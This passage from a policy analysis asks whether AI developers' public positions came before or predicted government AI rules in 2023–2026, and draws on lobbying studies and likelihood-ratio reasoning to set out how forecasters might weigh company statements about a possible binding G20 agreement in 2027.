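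The strict rule makes more difference. It excludes OpenAI's proposal for an inspecting agency, because the 2023 post was a sketch for the distant future, not a plan for a law. The request for testing is dated from the plan OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 instead of from Altman's testimony. Its six-month window therefore closed two days before the cut-off, and the longer windows are still open. Chip controls no longer count as a pair, because the first detailed request, made by Anthropic in March 2025, came 29 months after the controls.

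Transparency remains the only issue on which companies moved before governments, but their lead shrinks from four months to three weeks, the time between Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and Newsom's signature. Even that lead is nominal, because a state senator had written the bill before Anthropic endorsed it.

### Who retreated first in 2025

Both AI developers and the American government supported less regulation in 2025 than they had in 2023. If companies lead governments, the developers' support should have fallen first.

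OpenAI moved first on international oversight. By July 2024, Altman had gone from backing an international inspection agency to calling it "just one potential model". That was six months before Trump took office and 14 months before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN, so Washington's change of policy can't explain OpenAI's retreat. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI influenced Washington, since no American government had ever accepted such an agency and a new president is enough to explain the harsher tone.

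On domestic rules, by contrast, the US government moved first. OpenAI stopped asking for binding federal tests only after Trump revoked the duty to report test results in January 2025. In summer 2024, OpenAI had opposed California's bill but still said it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. In March 2025 it asked for "purely voluntary" testing, and in May Altman called prior approval "disastrous".

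When positions became stricter again in 2026, OpenAI moved before the White House, going by the dates of their statements. In February the White House was still fighting transparency laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, and that the bill died in the Senate. A week later Altman told the Delhi summit that the world urgently needed to regulate AI, though OpenAI gave up almost nothing by saying so.

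The written proposals came later, after officials had also moved. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some members of the administration publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI" before the first draft of Trump's order appeared in May. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine may go on sale, so the comparison implied approval before release. On 10 June, Amodei asked for a regulator with a similar power. The administration had abandoned the idea by then, and the order Trump signed on 2 June expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

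In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill on 4 June with a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and would also have required audits of frontier developers twice a year. Given its length, the sponsors had almost certainly started work before OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June. OpenAI must have started earlier too, so publication dates a few days apart can't show who led.

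### Rules that no developer asked for

A forecaster who waited for a company request would have missed most of what governments did. No developer asked for the EU's duties on general-purpose models, China's registration system, the Council of Europe's treaty, the nuclear statements or the incident channel between the US and China. Amodei had called for an agreement with China 13 days before the two governments announced the channel, but he had not proposed one, and officials had probably started to prepare Xi's visit well before his essay.

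The channel also illustrates how little governments need from developers when they agree on something modest. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". In November Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Developers have asked for common testing methods, though mostly for methods developed among democracies.

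Governments sometimes acted despite industry opposition. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, SB 5. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June, Anthropic objected to the export-control order on two of its models but had to obey it.

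In other cases opposition changed a rule without stopping it. Trump planned to sign his order on voluntary testing on 21 May. Lennett reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Twelve days later Trump signed a similar order, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The campaign plausibly helped to shorten the review, but Trump had also worried about losing ground to China.

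Most of the rules that governments adopted without developers asking for them cover talks between states, what armies and public authorities may do, or a rival's access to equipment. Developers had little reason to ask for these rules. On this list, only the EU and China placed lasting duties on developers who had not asked for them. So the absence of a request is very weak evidence of whether a modest rule is coming. It may be better evidence of whether a strict one is coming, but two cases are not enough to tell.

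### Setting aside the shocks of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials and developers at the same time, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July was a second shock. If both sides were reacting to these events, we can learn little from which side reacted first.

The simplest way to remove the effect is to ignore everything after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos. This excludes the rows on pace and the incident channel, and all of that year's return to stricter positions except Altman's speech in Delhi. A company moved first in three of the six remaining rows, and a government did in the other three. California's transparency law is still the only case in which a government granted a request.

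ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was an earlier shock of the same kind. China published its draft rules on generative AI the following April, Altman asked for licences in May, and the European Parliament approved duties for foundation models in June. If we also set aside the reactions to ChatGPT, we lose the rows for the agency, American testing and the EU's duties. That leaves one row in which a company moved first and two in which a government did.

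This check probably removes too much. Mythos was a company's own product, and Anthropic chose to publish what it could do, so this was not an outside event that affected companies and governments alike. If Anthropic had said nothing, officials would have learned of the danger later, perhaps from a victim. Part of what looks like a common cause may therefore be company influence through disclosure. If that is right, governments responded more to a developer's account of what its model could do than to its opinions on regulation, and the technical reports developers publish with their models deserve at least as much attention as their policy essays.

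The British case at the end of November was even less clear. According to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying Politico, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was preparing to tell a parliamentary committee about his plans for AI. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had convinced him that the matter was serious. He asked Britain's AI Security Institute to set out its strongest concerns in a letter. On Saturday 28 November he phoned Amodei and Hassabis, and on Monday he warned the committee that AI was close to escaping human control. Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals for limits the same day.

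Prime Minister Burnham and two developers called for stronger controls within a single day, two days after he had spoken to one of those developers. The conversation may have influenced Burnham, or Amodei, or neither. Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, told Politico that the government had discussed making AI central to Britain's G20 presidency before Burnham took office. This suggests that the conversation did not start the policy, though it might have made his language stronger.

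### Results by government

The US federal government has led on chips and on talks with China, but it has not granted any request for binding rules on its own developers. Legislators have recently come much closer to such rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

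One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the first to address how fast AI capabilities grow. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, require companies to set limits on that growth and keep to them. The draft appeared within a week of Amodei's outline for a law and less than three months after he first asked the industry to slow down. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, much as he had proposed placing independent evaluators there. If Congress passed it by September 2028, the table would show a second company lead under the 24-month window. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

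A second bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Altman asked for a similar requirement in 2023 and rejected it in 2025. If the bill became law, the table would show his company several years ahead of the government on a rule the company no longer wanted.

In the third case, a developer followed a legislator. Trahan announced on 19 November that her FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand. Eleven days later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which he had not asked for in June. The elections probably influenced both. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

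American states are the only places where a developer's request has preceded a binding rule on developers and helped shape it. Even there, legislators wrote the bills and companies negotiated over them.

The EU moved before developers did at every stage. Developers asked for lighter duties before negotiators settled the AI Act, and most of the leading American developers signed its code of practice more than a year and a half later. Their positions helped predict what the Act would contain but not whether it would pass.

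The British government has done more to convene other countries than to legislate. It has set no binding limit on frontier developers, so the table has no date for one. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press (2026). Enikos reports that he also told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Officials expect to begin with technical standards that companies would largely police themselves. Many think the United States, China or both would resist a formal global agreement.

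Britain depends less than other countries on what developers disclose. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. The institute's testers can discover a danger without waiting for a company to announce it, so company statements should be less useful for forecasting British policy than American policy.

In China, the government moved first wherever the record allows a comparison. But Chinese developers lobby in private, so they may have made requests that were never reported. The coding rules assume that a company made no request if none is public. That is fair for American companies, which publish their demands, but it may make the Chinese government look more independent of its companies than it is.

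### Had officials told the companies what was coming?

A developer that publishes a proposal shortly before a government announces a rule may only appear to have moved first. An official may have mentioned the forthcoming rule to the developer before it published the proposal, which would mean the government had moved first in private.

The contacts this would require did take place. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that a senior official, on a May 2026 call with reporters about the development of Trump's order, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met the government about cybersecurity. The White House then invited leading AI executives to a signing in May, which it cancelled. OpenAI almost certainly knew an order was coming when it prepared the plan it published on the day Trump finally signed.

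But a tip-off explains the timing of these requests better than their content. OpenAI asked for tests required by law, but the order made them voluntary. In June 2025 Amodei was attacking an administration-backed ban on state AI laws. The 2023 requests are even harder to explain this way, because no government was preparing an international agency that officials could have told OpenAI about.

Officials also kept some plans private. Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone when the export-control order arrived on 12 June, and it would probably have been better prepared if it had known in advance.

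Dated records such as calendars, visitor logs and emails could settle the question in particular cases, because they would show whether a meeting came before a company's statement and what officials said there. TIME obtained documents of this kind from the European Commission in 2023. American lobbying filings can't replace them, because they list the agencies a company contacted in a quarter but not the dates. More records may emerge next year, when Democrats control both houses of Congress. Legislators have said they will examine the White House's ties with industry, among other subjects, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

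The wording of company proposals could also provide evidence. If a developer's plan contained an unusual threshold or deadline that also appeared in an unpublished government draft, either the developer or the government had probably seen the other's work. Investigators would still need the dates of both drafts to know which came first.

A third test needs no confidential documents. If companies moved first because officials tipped them off, developers should anticipate the rules that officials discussed with them but not those kept secret. The order of 12 June surprised developers, which fits that prediction, but a single surprise could be chance. The test will become useful only after several more rules, some prepared with the industry and some without it.

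### How little eight rows can support

Companies came first in four of the eight rows and governments in the other four. A standard statistical test could rule out chance only if one side came first in all eight, and a split of seven to one would fall slightly short.

The success rate of company requests is equally uncertain. The six-month window has closed for three of the four requests, and governments granted one of those three. If the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

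The three requests are not a random sample. OpenAI made two of them six days apart in May 2023, so those are closer to one observation than two. OpenAI and Anthropic made every request in the table. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not the first to ask for any of these rules, so the comparison provides little information about them.

A different selection of rows could also change the result. The table contains one of the 131 state AI laws that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted as enacted in 2025, though most of the others have nothing to do with frontier models. Hassabis proposed an expert panel like the IPCC in October 2023, and the UN created one in August 2025. Adding that panel as a ninth row would give companies a second lead, of 22 months, although academics had made similar proposals before Hassabis.

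The EU's duties show that governments can regulate developers even when developers have not asked them to, and OpenAI's 2023 requests show that developers can ask for measures that governments have not already decided to take. The table's eight rows are too few to show how often either happens.

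## How far a company's position should shift a forecast

Researchers have studied lobbying on hundreds of American laws and regulations in other fields, a much larger sample than eight AI rules. None of the studies below covers an international limit on a technology, but they help show which positions companies tend to take before a change in policy and which they would have taken whether or not policy changed.

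### What lobbying money achieves

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the federal government. They chose the issues at random, which avoids the usual problem of studying only famous fights. They found that 60% of the campaigns did not change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Leech, who also worked on the book, and Pfaff report that the team followed the issues for four years and that the groups with the most money were usually not the most likely to win.

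Money may have mattered before those four years began. An industry that shaped a policy long ago only has to defend it, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that Washington strongly favours existing policy. According to a Cato Institute review, money at least secures a place in the debate.

Existing policy has the same advantage in AI, so a developer that wants a binding federal limit has to overcome that advantage, while one that doesn't want a limit can often stay quiet. In an earlier paper on the same 98 issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of existing policy engaged in far fewer activities than its challengers. Silence from Google or Meta about a proposed treaty would therefore be poor evidence that they accept it.

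The 40% success rate that Baumgartner and colleagues found is a poor starting estimate for an AI treaty campaign, because most of their 98 issues needed only the American government to act. But they also found that policy tends to change a lot when advocates finally win. A run of failed requests could therefore still be followed by a sudden large change, and a forecaster shouldn't expect steady progress up the commitment scale.

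### Businesses and the wording of regulations

Businesses have more success influencing the details of a rule the government has already decided to write. An American agency normally publishes a draft regulation, invites comments and then issues a final version. Yackee (2019) explains in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that the public has a right to take part in this process but no right to influence the result.

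Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 regulations from 1994 to 2001 with the final texts. Only business commenters had an important influence on the content, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. Businesses sent more than 57% of the comments in the study and public interest groups sent 6%, according to the Center for American Progress.

Two other studies suggest limits to this influence. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) used 40 regulations and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence. *When Will They Listen?* found that, for regulations with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies changed the text in response to more than half of the requests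 to clarify wording, but much less often when a commenter wanted a different policy.

The 2026 study of AI consultations by Tran and colleagues can't show whether the same pattern holds for AI. It records what commenters cited but not whether they got what they asked for, because many of the consultations have not yet produced a regulation. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company may therefore leave the detailed legal argument to its association, which is a reason to read the association's comments alongside the company's own.

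The distinction between a rule's existence and its content carries over to AI. No American agency can write binding safety rules for frontier models until Congress gives it the power, and we can't tell from comments to an agency whether Congress will. If governments started negotiating a treaty, developers' positions would probably be a better guide to its definitions and exemptions than to whether anyone would sign it.

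### Nearly everyone supported the trade agreements

Trade agreements are the closest of these cases to an AI treaty, because Congress must approve a text the president has negotiated with other governments. Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2022), in *Lobbying for Globalization*, collected 803 lobbying reports that 112 firms filed on the ratification of 12 American trade agreements. About 30% of the reports clearly stated the firm's position, and the researchers found the rest in official company statements. The firm supported ratification in over 99% of cases.

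If almost every lobbying firm supports every agreement, company support doesn't help predict which agreements will take effect. Companies supported the 12 agreements, all of which the United States ratified, but they also supported agreements that failed. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports in favour of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, and Trump withdrew the United States from it on his first day in office.

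Company support was also a poor guide to timing. In 2008, 34 firms filed 132 reports backing bills to ratify an agreement with Colombia, but Congress didn't pass the bills. It approved the agreement three years later. A forecaster who took the firms' support as a sign that Congress would approve the agreement in 2008 would have been wrong.

A jump in a developer's spending on an AI treaty could mean that ratification is likely or that it is at risk. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that groups may mobilise when they already expect to win, in which case lobbying would predict success without causing it. On trade agreements, however, Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues found that a firm spent more when legislators were less likely to vote in favour.

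The near-unanimous support for trade agreements does not extend to an AI limit, because trade agreements open foreign markets to large firms, while an AI limit would restrict the largest developers. An AI agreement could offer developers a similar benefit by giving certified models access to every member's market. Developers might then support it for the same reason exporters support trade deals, and their support would be equally weak evidence of its chances.

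### Why some firms back rules that cost them money

Climate policy is a better comparison for a rule that raises costs. A firm may support such a rule if it would cost competitors much more. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses a simple model of two competing firms, in which a firm gains from regulation only if the rule raises its costs by less than half as much as its rival's. If a rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit that one firm makes and $25 to its rival's, the first firm gains enough customers to come out ahead. If the rival's extra cost is only $15, both lose.

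Kennard tested the idea on the 2009 Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The sample began with 8,216 listed American firms, but missing data left 2,722 and 531 observations for the main tests. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly backed it. Support was more common among firms whose competitors were in places that relied heavily on coal. An increase of one standard deviation in the coal reliance of competitors' locations raised the chance of supportive lobbying by about 70% relative to its usual rate. The firm's own reliance on coal made no significant difference.

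These are correlations, and firms with coal-dependent rivals may differ in other ways. But the motive also applies in frontier AI, where a few companies compete closely and a rule on testing or open release would burden some much more than others. The cost is harder to measure in AI, because no developer can estimate the cost of a capability limit until somebody specifies the limit, whereas an electricity company can estimate what a carbon price would cost.

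The bill's supporters influenced its text, which the House modelled on a draft from a business coalition that included BP and Alcoa. The bill passed the House in June 2009 but stalled in the Senate the next year.

Kennard's model also predicts that as a policymaker's own interest in regulation falls towards zero, firms that would benefit from a rule stop spending to support it, while opponents keep spending. Supportive lobbying is therefore partly a sign that officials are already open to the idea. OpenAI's requests for binding federal tests fit this pattern, stopping and resuming along with official interest in them.

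Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, combines both influences, drawing on how companies behaved while the EU was designing its carbon market.

| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm expects to lose from the rule | Opposes it | Hedges, for example by backing a milder rule |
| The firm expects to gain from the rule | Stays out of the debate | Supports it |

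A press release doesn't show whether a company supports a rule for its own sake or as a hedge against a stricter one. One way to tell is to see whether the support continues once the pressure for regulation falls, because a company that was hedging then has no reason to continue. By that test, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 looks less like hedging than OpenAI's support for compulsory tests, which lapsed that year. But even a hedge is useful to a forecaster, because it shows that a well-informed company thinks a stricter rule is likely.

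A company may also want an international agreement because it would keep lenient domestic rules in place. *Market responses to global governance* argues that firms under such rules can profit from a climate agreement that preserves them, as companies with free permits could in the early years of Europe's carbon market. A developer that backs an AI treaty might similarly prefer one in which every country accepts the others' weak tests. Its support should shift a forecast little until it says which obligations it wants.

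### Turning a signal into a number

The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should shift a forecast. It is how often the signal appeared in cases where the event followed, divided by how often it appeared in cases where the event did not. A ratio above 1 should raise the forecast, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged. Company support for trade agreements had a ratio close to 1, so it was nearly useless as a signal.

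To use the ratio, a forecaster has to express the forecast as odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 5% forecast means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a developer publicly supported 3 of the 5 rules that governments adopted and 4 of the 10 that they rejected. The shares are 60% and 40%, which give a ratio of 1.5. With so few cases, it is safer to add one supported rule and one unsupported rule to each group before calculating the shares. This pulls both shares towards a half and prevents absurd results, such as an infinite ratio when the developer supported none of the rejected rules.

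The adjusted ratio is 4/7 divided by 5/12, or about 1.37. A 5% forecast has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying these by 1.37 gives 1.37 to 19, or about 6.7%. The developer's support should therefore raise the forecast by less than two percentage points. A ratio of 3 would raise it to about 13.6%.

The result depends heavily on the starting forecast, as these calculations show.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
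|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 34.5% | 71.4% |

The size of the shift also depends on how a researcher codes individual cases. If the developer had supported only 2 of the 5 adopted rules, the adjusted ratio would be 1.03 and the forecast would barely move. If it had supported 4, the ratio would be 1.71 and the forecast would rise to 8.3%. Several of the matched steps in the previous section were hard enough to code that another researcher could plausibly code one differently.

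A ratio can be calculated for silence too. In the invented example, the developer was silent before 3/7 of the adopted rules and 7/12 of the rejected ones, after the same adjustment. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.73, which lowers a 5% forecast to 3.7%. Anyone who raises a forecast when a company speaks has to lower it when the company could have spoken and didn't, because otherwise the forecast can only go up.

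### Counting the same evidence twice

Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on 30 November 2026. Suppose each proposal alone justified a likelihood ratio of 3 (another invented number). Someone who treated them as independent would multiply the two ratios to get 9 and raise a 5% forecast to 32%. That would be right only if neither decision to publish influenced the other and nothing prompted both.

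The ratio for the second statement has to take the first as given. It measures how much more likely OpenAI would be to publish such a post after Amodei's if a binding rule were coming than if it weren't. Both companies had seen the same incidents and election result, so this ratio is probably only a little above 1. OpenAI had released its perplexity scores eight days earlier, which suggests that it wasn't simply replying to Amodei. If the second ratio were 1.2, the combined ratio would be 3.6 and the forecast would be about 16%.

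The other common mistake is to adjust a forecast for a company's reaction to government news that the forecast already includes. Say a government announces treaty talks, and a forecaster raises the estimated chance of a treaty from 5% to 10%. The next day, a developer welcomes the talks. Applying a likelihood ratio of 3 to that statement would raise the forecast to 25%, although the forecaster has learned almost nothing new, because companies usually welcome such talks, including those that lead nowhere.

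Amodei welcomed the incident channel between the United States and China, but forecasters who had already accounted for the channel should have ignored his statement. A refusal to cooperate would have been more informative, because few people expected one.

It is safest to update on government acts first and then consider what the company's statement adds. It also helps to group statements by the event that prompted them and give each group one likelihood ratio, because five developers responding to the same cyberattack in the same week are closer to one signal than to five.

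### A binding G20 text in November 2027

The British government hopes that G20 leaders will agree on its Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. The event to forecast here is agreement, by the end of that month, on a text that would legally oblige countries to limit frontier developers. A declaration that countries "should" manage risks would not count, nor would standards that companies police themselves.

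The starting forecast should be very low. G20 declarations are not treaties. After the leaders endorsed a minimum corporate tax in 2021, each country still had to write it into its own law. The summit is also less than a year away, and neither the United States nor China has accepted any binding international limit on its developers.

The positions of the US and Chinese governments come next, because either could prevent negotiations on a binding text. An offer from Washington or Beijing to negotiate obligations would justify a larger change in the forecast than anything a company is likely to say. Once a forecaster has made that change, company praise for the offer should not change the forecast again.

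A company statement should raise the forecast of a binding text only if the company would be more likely to make it when leaders are heading for a binding text than when they are heading for a voluntary one. Developers would probably endorse the compact in general terms either way, so a general endorsement should not change the forecast. If a developer asked governments to replace a voluntary clause with a legal duty, and said who should enforce it, the forecast should rise a little, but most of the probability should stay on a voluntary text.

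Serious negotiations would probably show up in lobbying filings before the summit. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues found 588 lobbying reports filed by firms between 2000 and 2011 that mentioned the American trade agreement with South Korea, but only 113 that named the bills to ratify it. Much of the lobbying therefore took place before Congress had a bill to vote on. American filings for July to September 2027 are due in October. If the leading developers' filings mention no international text by then, a forecaster should lower the estimated chance of a binding one, but only a little, since filings can be vague.

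### Which company acts should count most

A company can show that it means what it says by giving something up, but the forecaster wants to know what governments will do. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is good evidence that the company is sincere, but only weak evidence of what the G20 will do, because Anthropic could have made it whether or not any government was interested in a treaty. The most useful acts for a forecast are those a company would be unlikely or unable to take unless a binding agreement were becoming possible.

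The ranking below starts with the acts that should count most. It is based on judgement because no data exist from which to calculate their ratios.

| Company act | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts foreign inspectors who can enter without an invitation and report to other governments | Large | It exposes secrets and needs the home government's consent |
| Gives up a long-held demand to make a treaty possible, as if Anthropic accepted easier chip sales to China in return for inspections | Large | It would remove an obstacle that matters to the other side |
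| Google, Meta or a leading Chinese developer supports binding treaty wording | Fairly large | It would break with the company's past position |
| OpenAI or Anthropic supports treaty wording that names an inspector and penalties | Moderate | Others can compare the text with the company's later conduct, but both companies already favour some binding rules |
| Lobbies for ratification of a signed treaty | Small to moderate | Firms also lobbied for trade agreements that failed |
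| Delays its own model | Small | It says more about the company than about governments |
| Signs a voluntary compact or calls for global rules | Almost none | Companies do this when no binding rule is near |

Foreign inspectors rank first because a developer can't easily admit them without its government. After the export-control order of June 2026, inspectors from another country would probably need the US government's approval, so their arrival would be evidence of the government's position as well as the company's. Voluntary testing of American models by Britain's AI Security Institute does not count, because a developer can decline it. If the US government announced its approval before the inspectors arrived, most of the change in the forecast should come with the announcement.

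Lobbying for ratification is a weaker signal than its cost might suggest, because it comes after governments have signed. It can help forecast whether a treaty will take effect, but not whether leaders will agree on one in November 2027. Opposition to ratification could be more informative than support. Almost no firm in the trade study opposed an agreement, so a leading developer fighting a treaty that the others backed would be a real warning about its chances.

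If developers have not taken the actions at the top of the table, that is only weak evidence against a treaty. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* argues that attention and uncertainty lead firms to prefer gestures to commitments that outsiders could hold them to. It found that firms with experience of both American and foreign climate rules were less likely to plan emission cuts than firms with experience of only one set. American frontier developers now face rules from Europe and several U.S. states, so they may avoid firm commitments even if they expect a treaty.

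Detailed opposition from companies can be a reason to raise the forecast for binding rules. Google and Meta sent their letters against SB 1047 as the bill advanced through California's legislature, and companies have little reason to pay lawyers to attack a clause that nobody expects to pass. If developers began in 2027 to dispute how a draft G20 text defined an inspector's powers, a forecaster should conclude that governments were seriously considering inspections and raise the chance of a binding text, even if every company had asked for weaker text.
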